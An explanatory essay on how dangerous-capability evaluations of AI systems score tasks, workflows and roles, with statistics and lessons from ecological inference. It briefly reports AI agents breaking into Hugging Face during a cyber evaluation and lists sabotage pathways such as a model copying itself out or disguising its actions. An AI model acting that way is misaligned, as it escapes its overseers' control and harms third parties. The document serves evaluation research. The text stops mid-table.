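# How the unit of analysis changes conclusions from AI dangerous capability evaluations

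## Background: what these evaluations measure and the three levels at which they are scored

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause severe harm, or help someone cause it, for example by attacking a power grid or building a biological weapon. The evaluator gives the system a harmless substitute task, such as breaking into a practice network or answering questions about laboratory procedure, and infers from the results what the system could do outside the test.

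A system that finds a planted flaw in one program can find at least that flaw. Concluding that it could carry out a break-in from start to finish, or do the work of a professional attacker, requires a longer inference. The same system can look dangerous on one of these measures and safe on another. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide by Carter Musheno from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous only when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a fluent explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone who has no centrifuges.

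### Origins, evaluators and decisions

Dangerous capability evaluation took its present form in 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues) argued that developers should test general-purpose models for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Very few existing tests targeted harms of that size. The paper's 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that would have to do the testing. It divided the work into dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model is able to do, and alignment evaluations, which test what it is inclined to do.

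They also listed nine capabilities to look for, which vary widely in scope. Cyber-offence includes writing code to exploit a known vulnerability, a single task with a clear end. Self-proliferation covers breaking out of a local environment, earning money, using it to rent computing power and operating many other AI systems. AI development ranges from assisting engineers to building new AI systems from scratch.

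Mary Phuong, one of the 21, led the Google DeepMind team that published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* in 2024. The team tested the company's Gemini models and, where whole tasks were too hard, counted partial progress by milestones. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of command-line agents, lists the domains as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

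Developers test their own models, and Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for that, because outsiders rarely have the same access or know as much about how a model works. Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) says it exists to give governments an empirical picture of how safe frontier systems are, and it has tested several models before their release. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, are a third group. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside tests often came shortly before release and covered only the finished model. Apollo was working towards an embedded role itself when it published this. The two largest American developers have since moved in the direction it wanted. Anthropic's *An update on independent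 evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the OpenAI pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. Access affects which unit of analysis evaluators can use, as well as their independence. An outsider who can only send prompts to a model can score tasks, but can't see how much of a research team's work the model does.

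Developers use the results to decide whether to start or continue a training run, whether to release a model and with what guardrails, what to report to others, and how tightly to secure the model against theft. Many tie these decisions to thresholds, levels of capability at which their own rules call for further safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method at Google DeepMind. The company defines a suite of tasks meant to represent the capabilities needed for misuse, maps each threshold to a measurable score on that suite, and typically uses a low score to argue that misuse is implausible and that the model needs no mitigations. Tasks that overstate the danger lead the developer to spend money and time on unnecessary safeguards, while tasks that understate it leave the model without needed safeguards when someone tries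 to misuse it.

### Task, workflow and role

Evaluators score systems at three levels, and ordinary software work shows the difference without any danger in it.

An atomic task is a self-contained task tested in isolation, with its inputs supplied. A typical example is fixing one bug. The evaluator provides the program and a bug report, the system changes a few lines, and automated checks show whether the bug is gone. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical work for AI agents, requires similar components in each test item: initial assets, an explicit deliverable, and scoring evidence that a person can inspect.

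A workflow is a sequence of tasks in which each step uses what the system produced earlier. For example, shipping a software feature involves working out what users want, designing the change, writing it across several files, testing it, answering reviewers, releasing it and watching whether anything breaks. An early misunderstanding of what users want can survive every later check and result in a well-tested feature they didn't ask for. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, also emphasizes that later operations depend on earlier results when it describes workflow benchmarks.

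A role is all the duties a person performs in a job, including choosing what to do next. A software engineer fixes bugs and ships features, but also does work that no one has listed in advance, such as deciding which of forty open bugs can wait, noticing that a service is getting slower before any customer complains, and telling a manager that a deadline is unrealistic.

These levels differ in how much of the work the evaluator supplies. If the instructions name the file that contains the bug, the evaluator has already done the step of finding it, and the score applies only to the remaining work. Length and difficulty don't determine the level, since a mathematical proof that takes a week can be an atomic task and a workflow can consist of three easy steps that take ten minutes.

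A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its level. *JobBench* (2026) covers 35 occupations with 130 tasks, fewer than four per occupation on average, and draws them from work that people in those occupations would like to hand over. That makes sense for studying delegation, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a system could hold any of the 35 jobs.

### Pass rates and repeated attempts

The simplest score at any level is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. AI systems behave partly at random, so the same system may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Evaluators therefore often make several attempts and report two further numbers: the probability of success in at least one of k attempts, written pass@k, and the probability of success in all k, written pass^k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) credits the first measure to Chen and the second to Yao and colleagues.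 If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A system with a pass rate of 0.8 that makes five attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once (probability 0.9997). It will probably also fail at least once, because the probability that all five attempts succeed is 0.33.

Which measure matters depends on the harm. An attacker running a campaign, meaning many attempts at the same goal, may need only one success if failures take little effort and don't alert the target. Pass^k is more relevant when a single failure ends the whole effort. Current systems can score very differently on the two measures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave a range of models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89 percent of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but its estimated chance of solving a task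 all 20 times averaged only 17.60 percent. Claude Opus 5 led on the stricter measure with 47.53 percent. The choice of measure also affects the ranking, as GPT-6 Astra came fifth by ordinary pass rate and second on the stricter measure.

The two formulas hold for one task at a time and give badly wrong results when applied to an average over many tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, has eight baseline runs on each of 128 tasks, with an overall pass rate of about 19.5 percent. From that average, the first formula predicts that the agent would solve 82 percent of the tasks at least once in eight tries, but the agent solved only 35 percent. The prediction was too high because the agent got the same result in all eight runs on most tasks. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, which left only 35 with mixed results. The second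 formula is even less accurate, predicting eight successes out of eight on about two tasks in a million, when the agent achieved this on 10 of the 128.

The remedy is to compute the measure for each task and then average across tasks. If a task has c successes in n attempts, the standard estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k).

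### The scored, the sampled and the claimed unit

Evaluators often score one thing and draw a conclusion about another, but the usual definition of the unit of analysis assumes that the thing scored and the thing the conclusion is about are the same. Both are easy to confuse with the unit that the evaluator samples.

The scored unit is the item that receives a score. Misidentifying it can produce absurd results, as a hypothetical example in *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows. An agent submits one program, which passes four of its ten automated checks. Under the usual rule that a program must pass every check, this is one failed attempt. But if an evaluator counts the ten checks as ten attempts, the formula for pass@5 gives 0.976, which implies near-certain success even though the agent's only attempt failed.

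The number of independent observations depends on the unit sampled. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gave each model fifteen tasks under three conditions, with five attempts at each task, for a total of 75 attempts per condition. Because attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, the study counted fifteen observations. To estimate the uncertainty, it resampled the fifteen tasks with replacement ten thousand times, keeping each task's five attempts together. Treating the attempts as independent would typically have made the intervals about 1.5 times narrower. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, cites a larger discrepancy from work by Miller, in which the proper standard error could be more than three times the naive one.

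The claimed unit is what the conclusion is about, and it changes the arithmetic even when the data stay the same. The 128 coding tasks are a good illustration. One baseline session made 512 attempts, four per task. Treating them all as independent gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points. For a claim about those 128 tasks and no others, that is too large, since a rerun on the same tasks would typically shift the total by only about 1.0 point. For a claim about the wider class of tasks that the 128 represent, it is too small. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance for the wider claim as

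(τ² + w) / M

Here M is the number of tasks, τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks, and w is the average sampling variance of one task's measured pass rate, which shrinks with more attempts. For the coding study, the formula gives a standard error of about 3.0 points. Unlimited further attempts at the same 128 tasks would reduce it only to about 2.9, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from which tasks were in the set. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the class. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

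In dangerous capability work, the claim usually extends beyond tasks of the kind tested. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two ways of judging whether a model would enable, say, a biological attack. A bottleneck assessment tests a specific capability that experts believe an attacker would need, and a poor result counts as evidence that the model would not enable the attack. In a threat simulation, people attempt a substantial part of the attack process from start to finish, with and without the model. Both methods aim at a conclusion about the attack, but the bottleneck assessment can fail in a way the simulation avoids, because the experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck.

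METR's work in 2026 covers a similar range. In June METR (2026) began an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. In November its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed how much AI was speeding up research across an entire company. That judgement drew on internal evidence, and Anthropic then redacted most of the best of it. A pass rate on software tasks is relevant to such a judgement, but nobody could calculate a company-wide speedup from it. Claims that go further beyond the test need more support, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues for machine-learning benchmarks in general. Evaluators seldom have the time or money to test everything at the level where the harm would occur, so they need to know when a score at one level supports a claim at another.

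## Stating the claim before choosing the test

Evaluators can't judge whether a score supports a claim until they have written the claim down, and first drafts are usually too vague to test. No result could contradict "the model is dangerous at hacking", for example. A testable claim specifies who is acting, what they want to achieve, what they start from, what help they have, how many attempts they get, and how likely success has to be. One such claim is that two people with ordinary IT skills, given the model, free scanning software, the name of a mid-sized company and 20 attempts, have at least a 50% chance of encrypting that company's file servers.

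Each answer changes the test. Without the two people, the claim is about a model acting alone, and a trial with human participants would measure the wrong thing. If the attackers start with a stolen password, the hardest part may already be done. The number of attempts and the probability of success are the easiest answers to leave out, and leaving them out can reverse the finding. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 3.4 percent of them has a one-half chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.5^(1/20) = 0.034). An evaluator who ran this attack ten times would have a 71 percent chance of seeing no successes, and could easily report that the model can't do it.

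### What the developers' thresholds are about

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in December, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower of these is a claim about uplift to a person, because a model crosses it by significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy a potentially catastrophic weapon.

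The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and it covers more of the six questions than most do. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The work runs from design to dissemination. A model crosses the threshold if it replaces a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would have needed to recruit if it had only 2023 AI models. The unit is therefore a specialist's role inside a team's workflow. Anthropic doesn't specify a number of attempts or a probability.

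A third threshold covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily. It describes a workflow and conditions of use, so the same model can fall outside the threshold if nobody gives it access to anything sensitive.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met by either of two tests, which use different units. The first is about roles, and is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is about the pace of AI progress, and is met if that pace doubles for reasons that likely relate to automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by about 81. Anthropic clarified in April that it did not mean doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

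*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two alternatives gave different answers within a day in November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though with some uncertainty, and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. On November 10 the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about a company's research. Someone who read only the system card would have misjudged where the company stood.

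OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but OpenAI applied the existing threshold for Critical cyber capability to its model Astra that summer. A model can meet that threshold in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, which is a task repeated across many targets. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish, given only a high-level goal, which is a workflow.

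On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. The explanation it gave matches the first alternative, that with the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. This explanation leaves open whether Astra could plan and run a whole novel attack from a one-line instruction. When a threshold contains an "or", the finding should name the alternative that the evidence supports.

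OpenAI's red line for self-improvement refers to a "superhuman research-scientist", which is a role. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for telling such a system from one that is superhuman only at narrow tasks.

*Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the five main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons measure uplift against a baseline without generative AI. The manipulation threshold concerns changes in other people's beliefs and behaviour, which don't fit any of the usual units. A model crosses the acceleration threshold once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. No test before release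 can show this, because the acceleration must already have happened. The automation threshold requires a model that can fully do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, which are very different claims.

| Threshold | Unit of the claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Uplift to a person | No specific test named in advance |
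| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Specialist's role within a team's workflow | No specific test named in advance |
| Anthropic: sabotage | Workflow, under certain conditions of use | Tests of component skills, such as disguising actions |
| Anthropic: replacing research staff | Role | Mostly tasks and benchmarks |
| Anthropic: doubled progress | Pace of research | Capability trends and forecasts |
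| OpenAI: unknown flaws in many systems | Repeated task | Cyber and coding evaluations, expert judgement |
| OpenAI: novel attack from start to finish | Workflow | The same evaluations and judgement |
| OpenAI: superhuman research scientist | Role | No outside evaluator for GPT-5.5 |
| Google: CBRN and cyber uplift | Uplift to a person or group | Scores on a suite of tasks |
| Google: manipulation | Change in other people's beliefs and behaviour | Google's own assessment and outside testing |
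| Google: acceleration | Pace of research | Overall judgement about research from end to end |
| Google: automation | Role (a whole team) | Judgement about which components AI does |

The widest gaps are in the rows about roles. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks alone could not support this conclusion because they did not set an upper limit on what the model could do, so METR also relied on earlier trends and information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and material supplied by Anthropic: scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

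Different measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared two figures for an unreleased Anthropic model. The model was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8 percent on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

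A suite of tasks that a model does alone can't show uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) handles its research thresholds more carefully, reporting separately that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and that AI is taking over some components while humans remain involved.

### What a failed step rules out

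A poor result in a bottleneck assessment rules out the whole attack only if every way of reaching the goal requires the tested step, nothing can substitute for it, and the evaluator tried hard enough to get the model to succeed.

Suppose a model can't write a working exploit for a company's web server. An attacker could still get in by tricking an employee into giving up a password or by buying a leaked one, so the failure rules out only one of three routes. If the model couldn't move from the first computer to the file servers, that would rule out all three, unless the leaked password belongs to an administrator who can reach the servers directly. In general, failures rule out the whole attack only when every route includes at least one failed step. Reliability engineers call such a set of failures a cut set.

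It is hard to know whether the list of routes is complete. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed eight pathways to catastrophic sabotage, from undermining safety research to a model copying itself out of the company. It argued, in part, that its models lack the covert abilities such sabotage needs, because they are poor at disguising their actions and at reasoning without writing it down. Mowshowitz agrees that this is probably true for now, but denies that ruling out eight pathways rules out all others. The objection holds however carefully Anthropic chose the eight, because a model's failures on listed routes are no evidence about unlisted ones. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about the threshold for novel biological weapons, which covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and leaves out other methods.

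A model can also fail because of how it was tested. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing first). The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. But omitting such techniques can have a large effect. A model that completes a step in one attempt out of ten will fail a single trial 90 percent of the time. With 20 independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise success, it will complete the step 88 percent of the time. Attackers can often recognise success because they can see whether they are logged in.

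### Why passing every step is not enough

Suppose a model passes three isolated tests: it finds a vulnerable machine on a practice network, logs in with a stolen account, and copies files to an outside server. On a real network, its scan in the first step sets off an alarm, the security staff reset everyone's passwords, and the stolen account no longer works. The model can still do each step in isolation, but here the first step causes the second to fail. The isolated tests didn't reveal this because the evaluator restored the network before each one.

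The evaluator also chose the order of the tests and told the model when to start each one. In the real attack, the model would have to realise on its own that it should look for a stolen account. This example also assumes that the model passes every step every time. If it passes only most of the time, its chance of completing a long sequence can be much lower than its score on any single step.

### Which unit suits which claim

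The right unit also depends on whether the claim is that a system cannot do something, that it can, or that it succeeds at a certain rate.

One success proves that a system can do something, as long as the success was at the level of the claim and the evaluator didn't supply anything the claim excludes. For a claim about a task, success on an atomic task is sufficient and takes little effort to test. For a claim about a workflow, the minimum is one successful end-to-end run. A few more runs are safer, with someone checking that the system didn't find a shortcut the real target would lack. Incidents can also provide the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was enough to establish, without a benchmark, that they could carry out an intrusion of that kind, though it doesn't show how often they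 would succeed.

The easiest way to argue that a system cannot do something is to show that it fails at an atomic task that every route requires. This can be fairly strong evidence, because a system that fails with the evaluator's clean inputs and clear instructions will seldom succeed at the same step without them. A failed end-to-end run is weaker evidence than it looks, because the system may have failed at something that a human partner would fix in a minute. The safest approach is to have skilled people attempt the whole workflow with the system's help, since they may find routes that the evaluator never listed. This is expensive, and new tools or better prompting can overturn the result later. Failing to show that a system cannot do something also doesn't show that it can. OpenAI needed another 25 days and further evaluations to get from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding about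 Astra.

Testing a claim about how often a system succeeds requires repeated attempts. The most reliable attempts are end-to-end runs from the starting state named in the claim. Combining the success rates of separate steps takes fewer resources, but it relies on the transport assumption, which is that rates measured in test states also hold in the states the system reaches by itself.

### The case for atomic tasks, and against relying on them alone

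Evaluators use atomic tasks, knowing that they don't test a whole attack, because a developer that releases a new model every few weeks can't stage a month-long intrusion for each one. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5, it chose a minimal set of tasks that could give a quick answer.

Evaluators can also repeat an atomic task from the same starting state to compare this month's model with last year's. METR, for example, could report that Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model it had evaluated had solved before. Atomic tasks also make faults easier to identify. METR saw that the model occasionally misread subtle instructions, which could take days to find in the records of a failed three-week run.

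Perhaps the best argument for testing individual steps is that it gives early warning. If a harmful workflow requires a certain step, models will be able to do that step no later than the whole workflow, and usually sooner. An evaluator who waits for the first complete success learns about the danger only once it exists. For this reason, Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical ones, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core on which it builds broader assessments.

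When models pass nearly all the tasks in an evaluation, any strong model is expected to pass, and a high score can't distinguish one that is good at well-defined tasks from one that could do a researcher's job. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of automated research had saturated in this way by August 2026, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Developers don't necessarily respond with larger tests. In February Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out its earlier research threshold had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

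Atomic tasks also leave out some of the decisions that make a job hard. On a separate, more open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. Whoever writes a well-specified task has already made those choices for the model, so a high score can overstate how well the model would do in a role.

Claims about the pace of research are even further from what such tasks measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold on July 15. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version of Anthropic's risk report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the doubling that the threshold requires. Zinner also reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations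 still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it. More task scores would do little to settle the question, because it depends on how fast research would have gone without AI. Even with extensive internal data, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

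## What research on ecological inference says about moving between levels

Social scientists have worked on inference between levels for over a century, often because the data they want are secret. For example, election officials publish vote totals for each precinct but not how each person voted, so a researcher who wants to know how immigrants voted has to infer it from the totals. This is called ecological inference because the data describe people's surroundings, such as a precinct or a state. Evaluators of AI systems usually have the opposite problem, since they have detailed scores on the parts and want to know about the whole. Much of the mathematics applies in both directions.

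### Why a correlation can change sign

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 US census to correlate foreign birth with illiteracy at several levels. Among individuals aged ten and over, the correlation was +0.118, with 9.9 percent of immigrants illiterate against 3.1 percent of people born in the country. Across states, the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.526. Someone with only the state figures would probably have concluded that immigrants were more literate than people born in the country.

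The sign changes because immigrants tended to settle in states where most people could read, while the South had few immigrants and a lot of illiteracy. In a typical state, immigrants were less literate than their neighbours, but they lived in the more literate states. Robinson's equation relating the levels can take this form:

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √((1 − η_X²)(1 − η_Y²)) r_w

Here r is the correlation among all individuals, r_e is the correlation across groups and r_w is the average correlation within groups. The two η terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly each characteristic clusters by group. If both were 0.2, the correlation across states would have a weight of 0.04 and the correlation within states a weight of 0.96, so even a strong negative correlation across states would barely affect the correlation among individuals. Robinson concluded that the individual and group correlations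 are almost never equal in real data, and that researchers should stop using one in place of the other. Inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among groups is called the ecological fallacy.

The same thing can happen with AI systems. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models on practice networks and finds that the models that issue more commands per attempt break in more often. Within each model, the long attempts may still mostly be failures, because a model that gets in quickly can stop early. In that case, a monitor set up to watch for long attempts would mostly flag failures.

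The atomistic fallacy is an inference in the other direction, from the parts to the whole. Someone who had only Robinson's figures for individuals would expect states with more immigrants to have more illiteracy, but they had less. The atomistic fallacy is the more common risk in dangerous capability work, because most of the evidence comes from tasks and most of the claims are about workflows or roles. If AI makes every engineer in a company twice as fast at writing code, the company's research may speed up very little, because the engineers may all be waiting for the same computers to run their experiments.

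### What totals can tell you without assumptions

Robinson's state percentages come from the row and column totals of a table, called its margins. The correlation among individuals depends on the cells inside the table, and many different sets of cells can have the same margins. The political scientist Gary King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, illustrates this with a hypothetical referendum. In one precinct, 40 percent of voters are women and 40 percent of voters oppose the measure. In another precinct of the same size, both figures are 60 percent. These totals are consistent with opposition from 80 percent of men and only 20 percent of women across both precincts, even though the pattern suggests that women oppose the measure.

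In 1953 Duncan and Davis showed that a table's row and column totals still limit the values its cells can take. *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008) reproduces Duncan and Davis's example of employed women in Chicago in 1940. The totals below come from the census, and the ranges are the values those totals allow.

| | Domestic service | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,073 to 33,674 | 348,578 to 376,179 | 382,252 |
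| Nonwhite | 0 to 27,601 | 0 to 27,601 | 27,601 |
| Total | 33,674 | 376,179 | 409,853 |

There were 33,674 women in domestic service but only 27,601 employed nonwhite women, so at least 6,073 of the domestic workers must have been white. This means that between 1.6 and 8.8 percent of white women were in domestic service, a fairly narrow range for a calculation that makes no assumptions. For nonwhite women, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent based on the totals alone.

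The pass rates for individual steps are margins in the same sense, and success at both steps is an inner cell. Suppose a model breaks into 80 of 100 practice networks. In a separate test on the same networks, the evaluator places the model inside each one, and it reaches the file server in 70.

| | Reaches the server | Doesn't reach it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks in | 50 to 70 | 10 to 30 | 80 |
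| Doesn't break in | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model could pass both tests on as few as 50 networks or as many as 70. In general, if two tests have pass rates p and q, the share of cases that pass both lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). Multiplying the two rates gives 56 percent, but that assumes the successes are independent. If the same badly defended networks are easy in both tests, the true figure will be higher. An evaluator who kept the results for each network could count the networks on which the model passed both tests, but reporting only the two rates discards this information.

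The possible range for how often both steps succeed is narrow when both pass rates are high. If each step has a pass rate of 95 percent, both succeed in 90 to 95 percent of cases. With pass rates of 30 and 40 percent, the range is 0 to 30 percent, and it's usually wider with many steps. The upper limit is often more useful for safety, since a required step that succeeds 2 percent of the time limits the whole workflow to a 2 percent success rate per attempt.

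These limits apply to a real attack only under the transport assumption, that the pass rates still hold when the model does the steps in sequence. Suppose the model's break-ins set off alarms, and as a result it reached the server in only 40 percent of the networks it had broken into. It would then complete both steps on 32 of the 100 networks, below the calculated minimum of 50.

### Assumptions that turn a range into one number

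Someone who needs a single figure has to add an assumption. In 1953 Goodman worked out what regression would require, and warned that it could reveal individual behaviour only "in very special circumstances". If a fraction x of a precinct's voters are Black and the rest are white, a candidate's share of the vote is

y = β₁x + β₂(1 − x)

where β₁ is the share of Black voters who chose the candidate and β₂ is the share of white voters who did. Each precinct has its own β₁ and β₂, so every additional precinct brings one more equation and two more unknowns. Goodman's constancy assumption is that β₁ and β₂ are the same everywhere, which means that people in each group vote the same way wherever they live. Two precincts with different racial compositions are then enough to solve for both.

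Cho and Manski give the example of a Democratic candidate who gets 60 percent of the vote in a precinct where 30 percent of voters are Black, and about 51 percent where 45 percent are. If each racial group's support is the same in both precincts (the constancy assumption), 19 percent of Black voters and 78 percent of white voters supported the candidate. If instead everyone in a precinct votes alike regardless of race (the "neighborhood model"), Black support was about 54 percent. Which assumption is right can't be determined from the vote totals, and the difference could decide a court case about racial voting.

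Researchers can look for one sign of constancy. If it held exactly, every precinct would fall on a single straight line, as *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* points out. When constancy fails, Goodman's regression can produce impossible estimates. King describes a 1994 trial over Ohio's state legislative districts in which an expert witness used a version of this method, which the US Supreme Court had accepted in similar cases. The witness estimated that 109.63 percent of Black voters in one district had voted for the Democrat. Of the 23 estimates in his statement, 13 were above 100 percent. The other ten were possible, but that is little reason to believe them because they came from the same method.

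Evaluators make a similar assumption when they treat a pass rate as depending only on the type of task and not on the setting. Suppose a developer publishes only overall scores on two suites of hacking tasks. The model scores 70 percent on a suite in which a fifth of the tasks involve writing exploits, and 50 percent on a suite in which three-fifths do. If the pass rate for each type of task is the same in both suites, the model succeeds at 30 percent of exploit tasks and 80 percent of the rest. But the scores are also consistent with success at 10 percent of the exploit tasks in the first suite and 50 percent in the second, perhaps because the second uses textbook flaws, and in that case the 30 percent estimate would be wrong for both suites.

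The transport assumption is also a constancy assumption, but across starting states instead of precincts. Evaluators can test it by running the step again from states that the model reached by itself, an advantage over political scientists, who can't rerun the 1990 Ohio election to see how each person voted.

King's method relaxes the constancy assumption. It calculates Duncan and Davis's bounds for every precinct, then assumes that the true rates vary between precincts but cluster around a single peak. King compared its estimates with known answers more than 16,000 times and reported that it works in practice even where older methods fail. In a 1998 review, which also appears as the chapter *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), the statistician David Freedman and his colleagues reported test cases in which King's estimates were far from the truth and his diagnostics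 were unreliable. The neighborhood model was more accurate in those tests, although Freedman's team had proposed it only to show how much the answer depends on the assumption. King replied in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999) that the review raised interesting issues but also contained misrepresentations.

Cho and Manski are closer to the critics. They accept that King's method is appropriate when its assumptions hold, but say that both its estimates and its stated uncertainty are unreliable when the assumptions fail. Later work has partly returned to bounds. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* allows a group's behaviour to change with the makeup of its area and gives a range of answers, which it checks against 8,430 datasets with known answers. The dispute suggests that evaluators could similarly check any method that estimates workflow success from step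 scores, by applying it to workflows they have also run from start to finish and measuring its error.

### Where the comparison with voters fails

Robinson could have calculated his state illiteracy figures by adding up the records of individual residents, each of whom counts once in a state's population. Nobody can calculate a workflow score from benchmark tasks in this way, because the tasks don't divide up a workflow as residents divide up a state's population.

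Some tasks overlap, so five tasks about breaking into websites may count the same skill five times. Other parts of the work, such as noticing that an approach has failed or deciding which machine to attack next, may not be tested at all. Roles are even harder to assess from task results because nobody has a complete list of what the job involves, and estimates of automation for an occupation can differ a lot from estimates for its tasks.

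King attributes the ecological inference problem to a lack of data on individuals, so a full set of individual records would solve it. In AI evaluation, the missing evidence is at the higher level. Even complete results on individual tasks would not show whether a model could carry out an attack, so evaluators need to run the whole workflow to find out.

An untested step also makes bounds from step scores lopsided. The model that passes both tests on 50 to 70 of 100 networks might fail every time at a third step the evaluator never tested, such as encrypting the files without triggering the backup system. If a real attack requires that step, the lower limit for the attack drops to zero. The upper limit is still 70, provided the pass rates hold in the real sequence. Step scores are therefore better evidence that an attack is unlikely to work than that it will.

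### How the choice of categories changes a ranking

Even with complete data on individual cases, a summary can depend on how the cases are grouped. When Robinson merged the states into the Census Bureau's nine divisions, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy went from −0.526 to −0.619. The correlation between race and illiteracy rose from 0.773 to 0.946, compared with 0.203 among individuals. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. In 1979 Openshaw and Taylor demonstrated it by regrouping Iowa's 99 counties in many different ways. The correlation between Republican voting and the share of older residents changed with the boundaries.

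Grouping tasks into categories can have the same effect on a comparison of AI systems. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 hacking tasks. Model A solves 45 of the 60 web tasks, 6 of the 20 cryptography tasks and 6 of the 20 reverse-engineering tasks (working out what a program does without its source code). Model B solves 30, 10 and 10, respectively.

| How the evaluator averages | Model A | Model B |
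|---|---|---|
| Over all 100 tasks | 57% | 50% |
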